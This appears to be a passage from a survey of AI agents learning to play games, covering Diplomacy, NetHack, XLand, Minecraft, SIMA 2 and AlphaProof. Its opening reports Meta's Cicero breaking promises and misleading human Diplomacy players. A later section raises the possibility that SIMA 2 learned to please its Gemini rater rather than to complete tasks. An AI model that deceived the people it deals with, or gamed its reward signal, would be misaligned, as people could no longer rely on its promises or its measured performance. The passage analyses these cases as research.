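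The blog post *we need to talk about cicero* points out that the plan could technically have changed between messages. Its author considers this an absurd way to judge deception, since England was misled either way. This objection to Meta's standard is reasonable, because checking each message against the plan at the time doesn't ensure that a player can rely on a promise.

The disagreement is also about how often Cicero deceived people. Wongkamjan and colleagues used a detector that found broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to each other. These rates are rough, because about half of the detector's alarms were false and it missed broken promises of alliance. They suggest that Cicero broke commitments less often than people did, though some of its deceptions may still have been serious. Players nevertheless marked 14.4% of Cicero's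 messages as lies, twice the rate for messages from people.

### Language models as players

By 2025, researchers were testing more general language models in Diplomacy. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned for the no-press game. It averaged 23.0% as a single player against six copies of other programs, including Cicero. All the programs played without their equilibrium search, so this figure doesn't show that it could beat Cicero at full strength.

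In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built a harness, code that connects language models to the game so they can play and negotiate without special training. Larger models played best, but smaller ones played adequately. A model therefore no longer needs Diplomacy training to take part, though these comparisons between models don't show how well it would do against experienced people. Such models have already learned human language, and many of the habits that go with it, from human text.

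### What the rules leave open

| Program | Simulator or rules | Score | Human data | Hand-written code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Rules of Diplomacy, in practice games and search | Win, or share of squared centres | None | Networks, equilibrium search, method of finding new actions |
| Diplodocus | The same | The same | Human games, for the imitation policy | Networks, equilibrium search, penalty |
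| Cicero | The same | Game results | 125,261 games, 12.9 million messages, internet text | Networks, planning, intents, message filters |

The rules of Diplomacy determine which attacks succeed, so self-play can work out good tactics from them. But they don't determine what an English sentence means, which support order people will read as an offer of alliance, or how long a player will resent a betrayal. Different conventions would work equally well among players who shared them. An expert who reviewed DORA's tournament games without knowing which program had played them remarked that the program didn't seem to account for vindictiveness. DORA lacked knowledge of the particular people it would meet, and no amount of computing could have derived that from the rules.

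A program could learn such things by playing with people, but people play slowly, and each program in the tournament got only 50 games with them. Researchers have also tried to train cooperative programs without human data. Bakhtin and colleagues note that this has had some success in simplified settings but has not produced results competitive with people in large cooperative environments. On the road, a program trained this way might learn that left and right are interchangeable and avoid committing to either too early, but it would still have to watch the traffic to find out which side people use.

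## NetHack: hand-written bots, trained networks and language models

DORA did badly at seven-player Diplomacy because it needed knowledge of other players that it could not get from the rules. NetHack, a dungeon game first released in 1987, has only one player, so a program could in principle learn everything it needs by practising, though there is a great deal to learn. In a 2021 competition, hand-written programs scored far higher than trained networks, and no program came close to winning. The first reported win by a language model came in September 2026, and the model played using code it had written.

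### One life in a new dungeon

A NetHack player guides a character through a dungeon of about 50 levels, drawn with letters and symbols on a text screen. The goal is to fetch the Amulet of Yendor from the bottom, carry it back up and offer it to the character's god on a final level. Players call this *ascending*. The game generates a new dungeon each time and contains hundreds of kinds of monsters and objects. If the character dies, the player starts over.

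*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that a winning game can last hundreds of thousands of steps. Small risks add up over a game that long. If a player has a 10% chance of dying in every 1,000 turns, its chance of surviving 37,000 turns is 0.9³⁷, or about 2%. Cutting the risk to 1% per 1,000 turns raises the chance of survival to 69%. A winning player therefore has to handle almost every situation safely, including ones it has never met.

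This makes NetHack closer to an open environment than Go, StarCraft II or Diplomacy. But it still has one fixed goal, and simulating it exactly takes little compute.

People seldom master NetHack just by playing it. They read guides written by other players, and *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) describes reading the game's source code as almost a rite of passage for enthusiasts.

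NetHack has no opposing player, so a program that trains on it learns from the rules and a score, without self-play. The program never gets an opponent of its own strength, and the monsters are no easier for a beginner.

Ryan and colleagues count two wins by bots before 2020, both in an older version of the game. One of them, in 2019, involved almost no skill at dungeon exploration. The bot, SWAGGINZZZ, used a cluster of rented computers to predict the game's random numbers, which let it arrange favourable outcomes. According to its makers' account, *SWAGGINZZZ*, a friend played by hand for the first six minutes, looking for a fountain, and the bot then won in about a minute. The whole game took 2,087 turns. NetHack's developers quickly fixed the weakness.

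### The NetHack Challenge

The 2021 challenge took place at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Entrants could train a network, write a program by hand or combine the two. The organisers, Hambro and colleagues, let programs use all 113 keyboard actions, up from 23 in an earlier research version of the game. They rotated the starting character's role, race, gender and alignment so that a program could not specialise in one kind of hero. A Valkyrie, for example, starts out much stronger than a Tourist.

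The organisers ranked entries by number of wins, then by median game score, then by mean score. Over 144 days, 483 people registered and made 631 submissions. In the final round, the organisers tested each submission on 4,096 games.

Hand-written programs took the top three places. The best one, AutoAscend, had a median score nearly three times that of the best neural entry, RAPH, and its best single game scored about five times as much. RAPH was a hybrid that relied heavily on hand-written rules. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) reports a more than fourfold gap in median score, but it may have left out hybrids like RAPH, which would widen the gap.

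No program won a game. AutoAscend's median score was about 5,300, just above what NetHack players call a beginner's score. In a sample of 20,000 winning games by people, the average was 6.98 million, about 1,300 times as high. AutoAscend did much better with strong characters such as Valkyries. About one in 20 of its Valkyries scored more than 30,000, and a similar share reached the tenth level of the dungeon. The score is only a rough guide to progress, because a player can win with as few as 12,200 points, and the Valkyries that scored more than 30,000 were not near a win.

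The ranking also affected how the programs played. A team could raise its median most easily by improving its results with weak characters, so some programs kept these characters on the upper levels, away from dangerous monsters. Food is scarce there if a character doesn't explore, and many of them starved. A program written only to win might have taken more risks and had a lower median.

### How AutoAscend decides

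AutoAscend has two main parts. The first reads the screen and tracks the character's inventory, the monsters in view and the layout of every level visited. The second chooses a *strategy*, a procedure for one kind of task, such as exploring a level or solving a puzzle. The strategies form a behaviour tree, a branching set of conditions that determines which one runs at each moment.

In AutoAscend, one strategy can interrupt another. If a monster appears while the character is exploring, the fighting strategy takes over. If the character is then badly hurt, emergency healing takes over. The programmers wrote both the strategies and the conditions for switching between them.

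In a fight, the program chooses among 34 options. It can move, strike, shoot or zap a wand in any of eight directions, which makes 32. It can also wait, or write "Elbereth" on the floor, a word that scares off many monsters. A hand-written formula scores each option, and the program takes the one with the highest score. For example, with invented numbers, if striking a jackal to the east scores 20, throwing a dagger at it 12 and stepping away 5, the program strikes.

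Three rules for eating led to a large improvement, especially for characters who are poor fighters:

1. Eat fresh, safe corpses from the ground until full.
2. If there are none, eat stored rations when hungry.
3. If the character is fainting from hunger, pray, but not within 500 turns of the last prayer.

The third rule depends on the fact that prayer can cure starvation, but praying again too soon angers the god. A learner would find this hard to discover because it would have to connect the punishment with a prayer it made hundreds of turns earlier, and it would seldom survive long enough to test the connection.

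michal_sypetkowski (2022), in *The 1st place (3/4 tracks) solution source code*, announced the release of AutoAscend's code, so later researchers could study and reuse it.

### Why the trained networks lagged

Even simple actions in NetHack can require several keys. To throw a dagger, a player presses one key to throw, another to pick the dagger and a third for the direction. A program pressing the 113 keys at random would produce a particular three-key sequence about once in 1.4 million attempts. AutoAscend's programmers wrapped such sequences into single commands. The networks often used a reduced set of keys, but learning was still slow. One of the standard networks spent much of its time opening menus.

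Planning gave the trained networks more trouble. The best hand-written programs had explicit goals, such as finding Minetown, an underground town with shops and a temple. Hambro and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning rarely discovers such long behaviours when there are many actions and few rewards. A programmer could read in a players' guide how strong each kind of armour is and write a rule, but they add that nobody knew a good way to give a network that kind of knowledge.

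RAPH's designers avoided part of the problem by writing rules to decide when to eat, explore or fight, and using reinforcement learning only for fighting, which brings in most of the points. AutoAscend's team also thought a trained network could improve their scoring of combat moves. Either design would resemble today's Stockfish, with a learned part inside a hand-written program.

Hand-written bots for StarCraft II had never beaten even a strong casual player. Bots may have done better in NetHack because the game waits for the player to move and its monsters don't adapt to a bot's habits. The networks in this competition also took far less computation to train than AlphaStar. The organisers supplied one that had trained on up to 500 million steps, and contestants shared another during the competition that reached a mean score of about 700 after less than a day on one graphics card. Neural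 networks still improved quickly, since the competition's best neural entry had nearly five times the median score of the organisers' 2020 network.

The result therefore favours hand engineering over learning on a small budget. A later experiment shows how much a larger budget can help in Craftax, a dungeon game used in reinforcement-learning research. Cornelisse (2026), in *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, trained a network from reward alone for 20 billion steps, at least 40 times as many as the organisers' NetHack network had. The network learned to make armour and cast fireballs, and earned 71% of the highest possible return. Because Craftax is much smaller, this is only indirect evidence about what the same method would do in NetHack.

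### Language models and hand-written skills

Language models offer another way to use the guides, because their training text includes much about NetHack. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (Jeurissen, Perez-Liebana and colleagues, 2024) presented NetPlay, the first agent to play the game using a language model without further training on the game.

Language models' early results on NetHack were poor. BALROG, a set of game tests for language models, includes the *NetHack Learning Environment* and scores progress in it from 0% at the start to 100% for ascending. The score depends on the deepest level the player reaches or its character's experience, whichever is further along. OpenAI's o1-preview did best of the models listed, averaging 1.57%, and GPT-4o averaged 0.37%. Each model played only five games.

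Such models could often describe a good strategy, but they had to carry it out one key at a time. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) tested whether hand-written code would help. They built CodeHack, a library of short Python programs called skills, and gave the models 78 of them for NetHack. For example, a model can choose the exploring skill once, and the code then moves the character through many rooms.

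Each skill consists of the situations in which it can start, a policy for choosing actions while it runs, and a rule for when it stops. In CodeHack, a skill can start at any time. It stops when its task is finished or something unexpected happens, such as the character losing health, and the language model then chooses the next skill.

The researchers compared models that could use only basic actions, only skills, or both. All of them had the same hand-written code for remembering maps and tracking belongings, so the comparison isolates the effect of the skills. These are averages over 14 models:

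| | Basic actions | Skills | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress towards winning | 0.69% | 1.98% | 1.88% |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.19 | 2.88 | 2.79 |
| Game score | 84 | 318 | 291 |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $0.59 | $1.36 |

Skills nearly tripled progress and cut the cost by 86%. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, reached the fourth level in 84% of games with skills and 3% without them, but it was still far from winning. AutoAscend's median score in 2021 was much higher than the average for the 14 models tested here, although several of those models were small and the two tests used different conditions.

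In MiniHack, which uses parts of NetHack for short tasks, GPT-5 had to find a wand and use it in a fight. It succeeded in 28% of attempts with basic actions and in 97% with the skills. On the hardest task, which combined exploring, fighting and using items, the skills raised its success rate from zero to 25%. Knowing the rules was evidently not enough for GPT-5 to carry out long sequences of moves reliably.

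Cupiał and colleagues also trained two smaller models on NetHack through reinforcement learning, with the change in game score as the reward. After the same number of updates, the average gain in dungeon depth was 7.2 times as large with skills as with basic actions, and 8.6 times as large with both. Part of the difference arose because the models saw more of the game when they could use skills. Each stretch of practice lasted 16 decisions, which could mean 16 moves with basic actions but many more with skills. That is an advantage of skills, but these figures therefore don't measure how much a model learns from each move.

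The skill library did not cover every situation. When the researchers removed groups of skills, performance generally fell less for models that could also use basic actions. Hand-written code worked best when the model could act without it in situations the programmers hadn't foreseen.

### GPT-6 Astra's win

*An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won the whole game on 21 September 2026 after 37,140 turns. The model played NetHack 3.6.7, a slightly later version than the one in the challenge, on the public server Hardfought. As far as Kenny could determine, no agent based on a language model had won the game before.

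In January Kenny tried to build a very detailed harness by hand, believing this was the way to win. For the September games Astra wrote the harness itself, and Kenny says he neither wrote nor read any of its code. The harness added some structure to the text screen, sent several keys at a time, and had helper programs for tedious work. It kept notes in files so Astra did not have to rely on one very long conversation. Astra had thus written its own equivalent of CodeHack's skills. Astra changed only the code around the model, whereas some researchers also let self-rewriting agents edit the code that directs the rewriting.

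The evidence is better than for most claims by a single blogger. Kenny links to the server's own log of the winning game and provides material on all three of Astra's attempts. The log can confirm that the account won, but not whether a person helped, which readers can judge only from what Kenny says and his records of the runs. Ryan and colleagues, who were working on a rival method, also accept the win.

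They are less impressed by how it happened, and describe the earlier wins by bots and AI agents, including Astra's, as narrow and dependent on lucky dungeons and easy characters. Astra played a dwarven Valkyrie, and Valkyries were among the highest-scoring characters for programs in the 2021 challenge. Kenny reports that Astra came close on its first attempt and won on its third. Three games are too few to estimate its usual success rate well. An agent with only a 5% chance of winning each game would still win at least one of three about 14% of the time.

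Astra's win is therefore not directly comparable with the challenge results, where programs had to play every kind of character thousands of times. But it shows that one agent can play well for tens of thousands of turns, which no entry in the challenge managed. The following month, *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) reported a similar success in another long game with agents that wrote their own programs.

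### Searching for a winning path

Ryan and colleagues work for Antithesis, a company that sells software for finding bugs. The software runs a program repeatedly with different inputs and looks for paths that lead to rare situations. The company has tested this technology on NetHack for years, because pressing keys extremely rarely leads to a win.

In November 2026 they reported that the system could find a way to win within five minutes in nearly 80% of NetHack games. Each game started from a different seed, the number NetHack uses to generate its random events. Half of the wins took less than two minutes. They describe it as the first system that can win quickly and repeatedly with any kind of character. These figures come from the company that makes the system.

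They also measure something different from Astra's win. Astra had to keep one character alive on a public server and could not take back a move. A search can try many continuations of the same game and keep one that works, so a death ends only one attempt. The player from the earlier example, with a 2% chance of surviving to the end, would have a 98% chance of surviving at least once in 200 independent attempts. A search can do better by returning to a good position instead of starting over.

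The 80% is therefore the share of games for which the system found a winning path, and a player with only one attempt at each game would win less often. AlphaZero also searched before each move, but in the real game its opponent could still play a move it hadn't expected. When a search runs on an exact copy of the game, including its random events, a path that worked once will work again.

Antithesis's result is a success for search and computing power, but people built the search system. Antithesis describes it as a tool that takes a partial description of a task and fills in the rest. AI agents then used this tool to win. Like AlphaZero's training, the method needs a simulator that it can run repeatedly.

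### What the winning model took from people

| Program | Simulator or rules | Score | Human data | Hand-written code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAscend | NetHack, for trying out the code | Game score, in the competition | None for training | Strategies, switching conditions, combat scoring |
| RAPH | NetHack, in practice games | Reward for the fighting network | None reported | Most skills and the rules for choosing between them |
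| Language models with CodeHack | NetHack, in play and in training runs | Change in game score, in training runs | The models' training text | 78 skills, memory for maps and belongings |
| GPT-6 Astra | NetHack on a public server | Winning | Training text, game's source code | None from Kenny; Astra wrote the harness |
| Antithesis | NetHack, run repeatedly in search | Winning | Training text of the AI agents involved | Search system |

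Kenny's experience counts against hand engineering in one respect. He had expected to win through a carefully made interface, but a stronger general model made that work unnecessary within nine months. This fits the pattern Sutton describes. However, Astra is a poor example of learning from rules alone, because its training text came from people, and NetHack players have been writing about the game for decades. Kenny also describes the attempt as "open book, including the source", so Astra could use the game's exact rules.

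Human players use the same help, so it doesn't make the win unfair, but it does change what the win is evidence for. AutoAscend's programmers read about NetHack and turned what they knew into code. Astra also combined human knowledge with code written for this one game, but it wrote the code itself. In 2021, Hambro and colleagues saw no clear way to give a trained network the knowledge in players' guides. Language models have since largely solved that problem by learning from text.

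Testing the model on an altered game could help separate this knowledge from the ability to learn during play. The test could change what the potions do, which corpses are poisonous and how often it is safe to pray, without giving the model the new source code. Existing guides would then mislead the model. To succeed, it would have to notice that they were wrong and work out the new rules before its character died.

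## Minecraft and generated worlds: learning without one fixed game

Changing NetHack's rules would create one unfamiliar game. DeepMind has trained agents on a very large number of them by writing software that generates games. This kind of training needs something to replace the self-play opponent, which improves along with the learner. A generator that produces tasks at random doesn't adjust to the learner's ability, so most of its tasks will be too easy or too hard to teach anything.

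### How an automatic curriculum chooses tasks

Reinforcement learning needs some attempts to go better than others. If a learner succeeds at a task with probability p, two attempts have different results with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50% when the learner succeeds half the time, about 2% when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, and zero when it always fails or always succeeds. An *automatic curriculum* is a procedure that measures how the learner is doing and picks tasks at which it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

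Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, built one for XLand, a generator of three-dimensional worlds and games. An XLand world is a walled area with floors at different heights and movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. A game gives each player a goal made of simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. In hide and seek, one player's goal is to see the other, whose goal is to stay out of sight. A task lasts two minutes, or 900 steps, and a player earns one point for each step at which its goal is met.

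Before a task enters training, the agent and a player that acts at random each try it ten times. The task must pass three tests:

1. The agent rarely gets a high score, so it has not already solved the task.
2. The agent nearly always does better than the random player, so it has something to build on.
3. The random player does badly, so the task requires some skill.

Stooke and colleagues give example thresholds. The agent must never score above 450, it must beat the random player by more than 2 points every time, and the random player must average less than 5. With those thresholds and some invented scores, the tests work like this:

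| Task | Agent's ten scores | Random player's average | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the sphere beside you | 700 to 850 | 60 | Reject: already solved |
| Find a sphere behind a ramp | 40 to 200 | 1 | Accept |
| Put a cube on a high floor | 0 nine times, 30 once | 0 | Reject: too hard |
| Stay out of the other player's sight | 300 to 420 | 280 | Reject: random play does well |

Thresholds that suit a beginner may hold back a stronger agent, so DeepMind trained a population of agents with different thresholds. When one agent did better than another across the range of test scores, the researchers replaced the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and slightly altered the copy's thresholds. They repeated the process for five generations. Each new generation began by imitating the previous generation's best agent and also had that agent as a fellow player.

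The first two generations used an unusual form of self-play. The agent earned points for reaching a goal, then for undoing it, then for reaching it again, as if playing both sides of a contest in turn. This encouraged it to handle objects and see what happened. An agent trained from scratch without this self-play or the task selection learned nothing useful. In a later stage of training, removing the task selection reduced performance by about 65%.

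### What the XLand agent could and could not do

Stooke and colleagues tested the final agent on 11,746 tasks kept out of training. It scored at least one point in all but a few percent of them, and the researchers concluded that people could not have solved the remaining tasks either. Most of these required the agent to make another player hold an object or stand on a certain floor. In one, a physics bug had put the object out of reach.

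Scoring at least once is a low bar, since one step out of 900 is enough. Performance on hand-written tasks gives a better idea of the agent's ability. The agent averaged 39% of the maximum score without practice on these tasks, and 77% after half an hour of further training on each. An agent trained from scratch for the same half hour averaged 9% and usually scored nothing. The earlier training therefore helped considerably with these tasks, although the agent still needed practice to do well.

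The agent's failures reflected the limits of the world generator. Training worlds never contained a pit without a way out, and when a hand-written task included one, the agent fell in and got stuck. It could build one ramp to reach a higher floor but failed when it needed several. In another task, the other player followed the agent everywhere, and the agent only had to lead it to a particular floor. The agent never discovered this strategy, though it learned it in an easy version of the task after half an hour of practice.

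### AdA and rules that the agent has to discover

Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, added hidden rules to XLand and trained an agent called AdA to work them out. One rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. The agent often has to discover such rules by trial and error. It gets several attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets after each attempt, but the agent keeps its memory. The network's weights stay fixed throughout the test, so AdA learns during a task only through what it remembers, using a way of exploring that it acquired in training.

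Training drew on a pool of 25 billion tasks. The better of two methods for selecting tasks estimated the agent's *regret*, the difference between the best possible score and the agent's score. An agent that scores 30 when the best possible score is 100 has a regret of 70. An impossible task has a regret of zero, because even a perfect player would score nothing. The method kept an archive of high-regret tasks and replaced them when it found tasks with higher regret. Since nobody knows the best possible score for most generated tasks, it estimated regret indirectly, for example from how wrong the agent's predictions were.

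Regret can also guide the choice of opponents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) presents a method that chooses the opponent and the world together, because the opponent and world that look most useful separately may not be the best pair. For example, a racing opponent that is good at sharp bends teaches little on a straight track.

AdA did better with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks. Bauer and colleagues also compared it with people on 30 hand-written tasks, and both improved at a similar rate. The comparison of their scores is less reliable because the human players reported a delay in the controls.

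People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not. One required using an object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. Showing AdA a human demonstration sometimes helped but did not overcome the limits of its training. KataGo had similar trouble with rings of stones, which were also rare in its practice games.

XLand has more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, but all of them involve moving around and arranging a few kinds of objects. Its agents did not need human data because people had written a language in which a computer could state every goal and check every result. A larger pool of tasks did make AdA better, and more varied worlds might extend it further. But adding tasks written in the same language cannot teach an agent anything that language cannot express.

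### Four routes to Minecraft's goals

Minecraft players explore a generated world made of blocks, gather materials, craft tools, build and fight monsters. The game has an ending, but players usually set their own goals, so researchers have to choose one. A common choice is finding a diamond. The player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, dig stone, make a better pickaxe, find and smelt iron, and make an iron pickaxe before mining the diamond. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Random play will almost never get that far, so every method needs a source of intermediate steps.

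DreamerV3 learned from reward alone. Like MuZero, it learned a model that predicts the results of its actions, but it used the model to practise on predicted sequences instead of searching through them before each move. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presents it as the first algorithm to collect diamonds from scratch, with the same settings as on over 150 other tasks. As with AlphaZero, the algorithm was general, but a single model covering many domains was still only planned. People also helped by rewarding the agent for each of 12 items on the way to a diamond and by making blocks quicker to break. Even with this help, DreamerV3 succeeds at the diamond task only occasionally, according to *TransDreamerV3* (2025), which describes a modified version.

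OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) got the intermediate steps from human players. Online videos show what players did but not which keys they pressed. Baker and colleagues therefore first trained a network on a small set of recordings that included the key presses, so that it could infer the keys from changes on the screen. This network then labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, and a second network learned to imitate the players. After further training with reinforcement learning, the second network crafted a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games. Baker and colleagues considered such tasks impossible to learn from scratch through reinforcement learning. Within a year, DreamerV3 had learned to collect diamonds from scratch, but it used easier controls than VPT's mouse and keyboard, so its result did not quite refute their claim.

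A later version, Dreamer 4, combined the two approaches. It learned a model of Minecraft from 2,500 hours of gameplay that OpenAI had paid people to record for VPT. It then practised only inside that model and did not play the actual game until it was tested. It obtained diamonds in fewer than 1% of hour-long games, but the method matters for uses such as robotics, where letting a half-trained system practise in the real world can be dangerous.

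*Voyager* (2023) describes a Minecraft agent that used the language model GPT-4 to propose tasks suited to its current situation, write programs to carry them out and revise the programs that failed. The agent stored programs that worked and reused them in later tasks and new worlds, without changing GPT-4's weights. It obtained 3.3 times as many different items as the earlier language-model agents it was compared with. When the researchers chose tasks at random, it found 93% fewer items, because many tasks were too difficult if it tried them out of order. Its programs controlled the character through ready-made commands, so it did not have to interpret the screen or use a mouse.

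By 2026 the best general models could play for days. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes a 141-hour test by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. Astra got further than any other AI system in the test. It then put its most valuable items in a chest, but a creeper, a monster that explodes, destroyed the chest and the bed where its character would return after dying. After discovering the loss, Astra did little except farm potatoes for several hours.

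Minecraft gave Astra no set task to do next, and Astra settled on one it could already do. XLand's first test would have rejected that task for training. Vals AI wrote that the model "appeared defeated", but the behaviour doesn't require that explanation. This is a second-hand account of one run, so it doesn't show how often such setbacks happen. Nor do such setbacks rule out beating the game, since the team of Gemini 4 Argon agents did so.

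All four routes relied on people for their sequence of tasks, through a list of rewards, recordings of play or a language model's training text. The results don't support a fair ranking of the routes, because the controls, time limits and goals differed.

### SIMA 2: a language model as teacher and judge

Google DeepMind's agent SIMA 2 has to choose tasks and recognise success in games that provide no score for them. The SIMA Team (2025) used the language model Gemini for both in *SIMA 2*. The agent is itself a small Gemini model that watches the screen and controls a mouse and keyboard. It learned to act mainly from recordings of people playing, and then through reinforcement learning on tasks that mostly came from people.

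Without this training, the small Gemini model succeeded in only 3.2% of the tasks in the training games, and a larger one in only 7.0%. SIMA 2 came close to the success rate of experienced human players in these games, but it lost some of its other abilities. Its score on a mathematics test, for example, was 15% lower than the original model's.

SIMA 2 could also complete some tasks in games it had not trained on. In Minecraft, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for its predecessor. The tasks were also difficult for people who had never played Minecraft, who succeeded in about 19% of a sample of them on their first attempts.

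The SIMA Team then let the agent practise by itself in ASKA, a Viking village-building game that was also new to it. One copy of Gemini proposed tasks that seemed achievable from the agent's current position. Another watched a video of each attempt and rated it from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. People had adjusted the rating instructions until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of examples. The agent then trained on its own rated attempts.

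| Test | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of ASKA tasks | Success on less than a quarter | Success on all of them |
| City scenes, used for practice | Initial rating | Higher on nearly all tasks, often by 25 points or more |
| Natural scenes, not used for practice | Initial rating | Higher on most tasks |

On the ASKA tasks, the agent's average rating eventually exceeded that of people who had played the game for several hours. The city and natural scenes came from Genie 3, a model that generates a world as the player moves through it. Most tasks in these scenes involved finding something, such as a lollipop in a sweet shop. The improvement in natural scenes suggests that the agent had not simply memorised the places where it practised.

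Gemini produced all the ratings in the table and had also supplied the reward during practice, so an agent that had partly learned what Gemini rates highly, instead of how to do the tasks, would also show an improvement. The team had automatic tests for ASKA that read text on the screen, but reported these gains only as ratings. A separate test, in which a person gave the agent instructions for progressing through the game, provides better evidence. After practice, the agent got much further than before and built a shelter within an hour. Learning what Gemini rates highly can't explain this result alone, although the test was small and the person was choosing the tasks.

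| Program | Simulator or rules | Score | Human data | Hand-written code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLand agent and AdA | Generated worlds and games | Points while the goal is met | None | World generator, goal language, task selection, networks |
| DreamerV3 | Minecraft with easier controls | Reward for 12 items | None | Network, method of learning and using a world model |
| VPT | Minecraft | Agreement with human actions, then rewards for items | Online video and recordings with key presses | Networks, method of labelling video |
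| Voyager | Minecraft | GPT-4's judgement of whether a task succeeded | GPT-4's training text | Instructions to GPT-4, game commands, skill storage |
| GPT-6 Astra | Minecraft | None for learning during the test | The model's training data | Vals AI's test set-up |
| SIMA 2 | Commercial games, research environments, Genie 3 | Task checks, then Gemini's ratings | Recorded play, human-written tasks, Gemini's training data | Rating instructions, training procedure, task checks |

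### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton argue more broadly in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI systems have already used most of the best human data, and that imitating it cannot produce knowledge that people do not have. They say experience has no such limit, because an agent that improves can reach new situations and learn from them. They expect future agents to learn over long periods from the results of their own actions, and this data to become far more important than human data.

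They also want rewards to come from the results of the agent's actions. If a person rates plans before anyone tries them, a good plan that the person doesn't understand will get a low rating, and the agent will learn to avoid it. Suitable rewards might include a student's exam results or measurements of a person's health. Silver later founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company, to develop AI that learns from experience.

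AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that experience can surpass human data in a game, but the evidence from more open worlds is weaker. DreamerV3 and AdA learned without human data, though only on tasks whose rewards people had defined. Voyager, SIMA 2 and GPT-6 Astra could attempt a wider range of tasks, but all started from human data. Silver and Sutton accept that agents can begin with human knowledge, so these results do not contradict them. It remains unclear how far an agent can go beyond that knowledge when nothing like the rules of Go defines success.

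Games come with a simulator, but practice in the real world is slow. The XLand agent's half hour of extra training contained 100 million steps, or about 154 days of continuous play. A single robot would need 154 days for the same amount of practice, unless other robots shared the work, and some mistakes would be expensive. An agent can instead practise in a learned model such as Dreamer 4's, but people have to collect the recordings that the model learns from. The agent can also learn to exploit the model's errors, which would not help it in the real world. SIMA 2's gains in Genie 3 do not show whether such practice transfers to the real world, because Genie 3 generated both the practice scenes and the test scenes.

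Choosing rewards is a separate difficulty. A health program rewarded only for lowering a person's resting heart rate might recommend a drug that did more harm than good. Silver and Sutton suggest combining many measurements and using people's feedback to adjust the combination. This brings human judgement back in, though they could reply that people judge a result better after experiencing it, as when they taste a cake rather than only read the recipe. Gemini's ratings in SIMA 2 fall between these two kinds of judgement, because they depend on what the agent did but reward only what Gemini recognises as success in a video.

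Mathematics and programming avoid much of this difficulty. A computer can quickly check a formal proof or run a program's tests without a model of the physical world.

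## Language models that set their own problems

Automatic proof checking let DeepMind apply AlphaZero's method outside games. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe AlphaProof, which learned to prove theorems by practising on problems that people had written. Other researchers have instead tried having a language model invent its own problems and train on solving them. Several of these systems have "zero" in their names because they use no human-written problems or answers. It is unclear how long such training keeps improving the model, and how much of the improvement comes from the human text it had already learned from.

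### AlphaProof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. A user builds the proof with short commands called *tactics*, and after each one Lean lists the known facts and the remaining goals. For example, to prove "if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true", a user can start with a tactic that assumes P and Q, which leaves "Q and P" to prove. A second tactic splits this into two goals, Q and P. Each goal then takes one more tactic to prove.

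AlphaProof treats proving as a one-player game. A network with about three billion weights suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain, and a tree search adapted from AlphaZero's explores the most promising sequences of tactics. Each tactic takes one point off the score, so shorter proofs score better. When a proof splits into branches, only the longest one counts. The proof above loses three points instead of four, and a proof that split into branches of five and two steps would lose five for them. This rewards splitting a goal into parts of similar difficulty.

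Every game of Go starts from an empty board, and self-play reaches every other position from there. Mathematics has no such starting point, so AlphaProof needed a large supply of problems. Hubert and colleagues trained a version of the language model Gemini to translate about a million human-written problems into Lean, with multiple versions of each, about 80 million in all. Many translations were wrong. On a sample of 50 Olympiad problems, the translation model got 60% right at the first attempt. But a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. As in XLand, the training system favoured problems on which the results were mixed.

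Like AlphaGo but unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaProof learned from human examples before it began reinforcement learning. Its network first learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of code and mathematics, and then imitated about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Lean's public library.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains again on the problem itself. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps, and a copy of AlphaProof practises on them and on the original. These are the results on 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students:

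| Method | Average computing per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 minutes on one TPU | 33.2% |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% |
| Practice on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% |
| Practice on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% |

Fifty TPU-days is a hundred times as much computing as 12 TPU-hours, so the table doesn't show that practice on variants beats a search that uses the same amount of computing.

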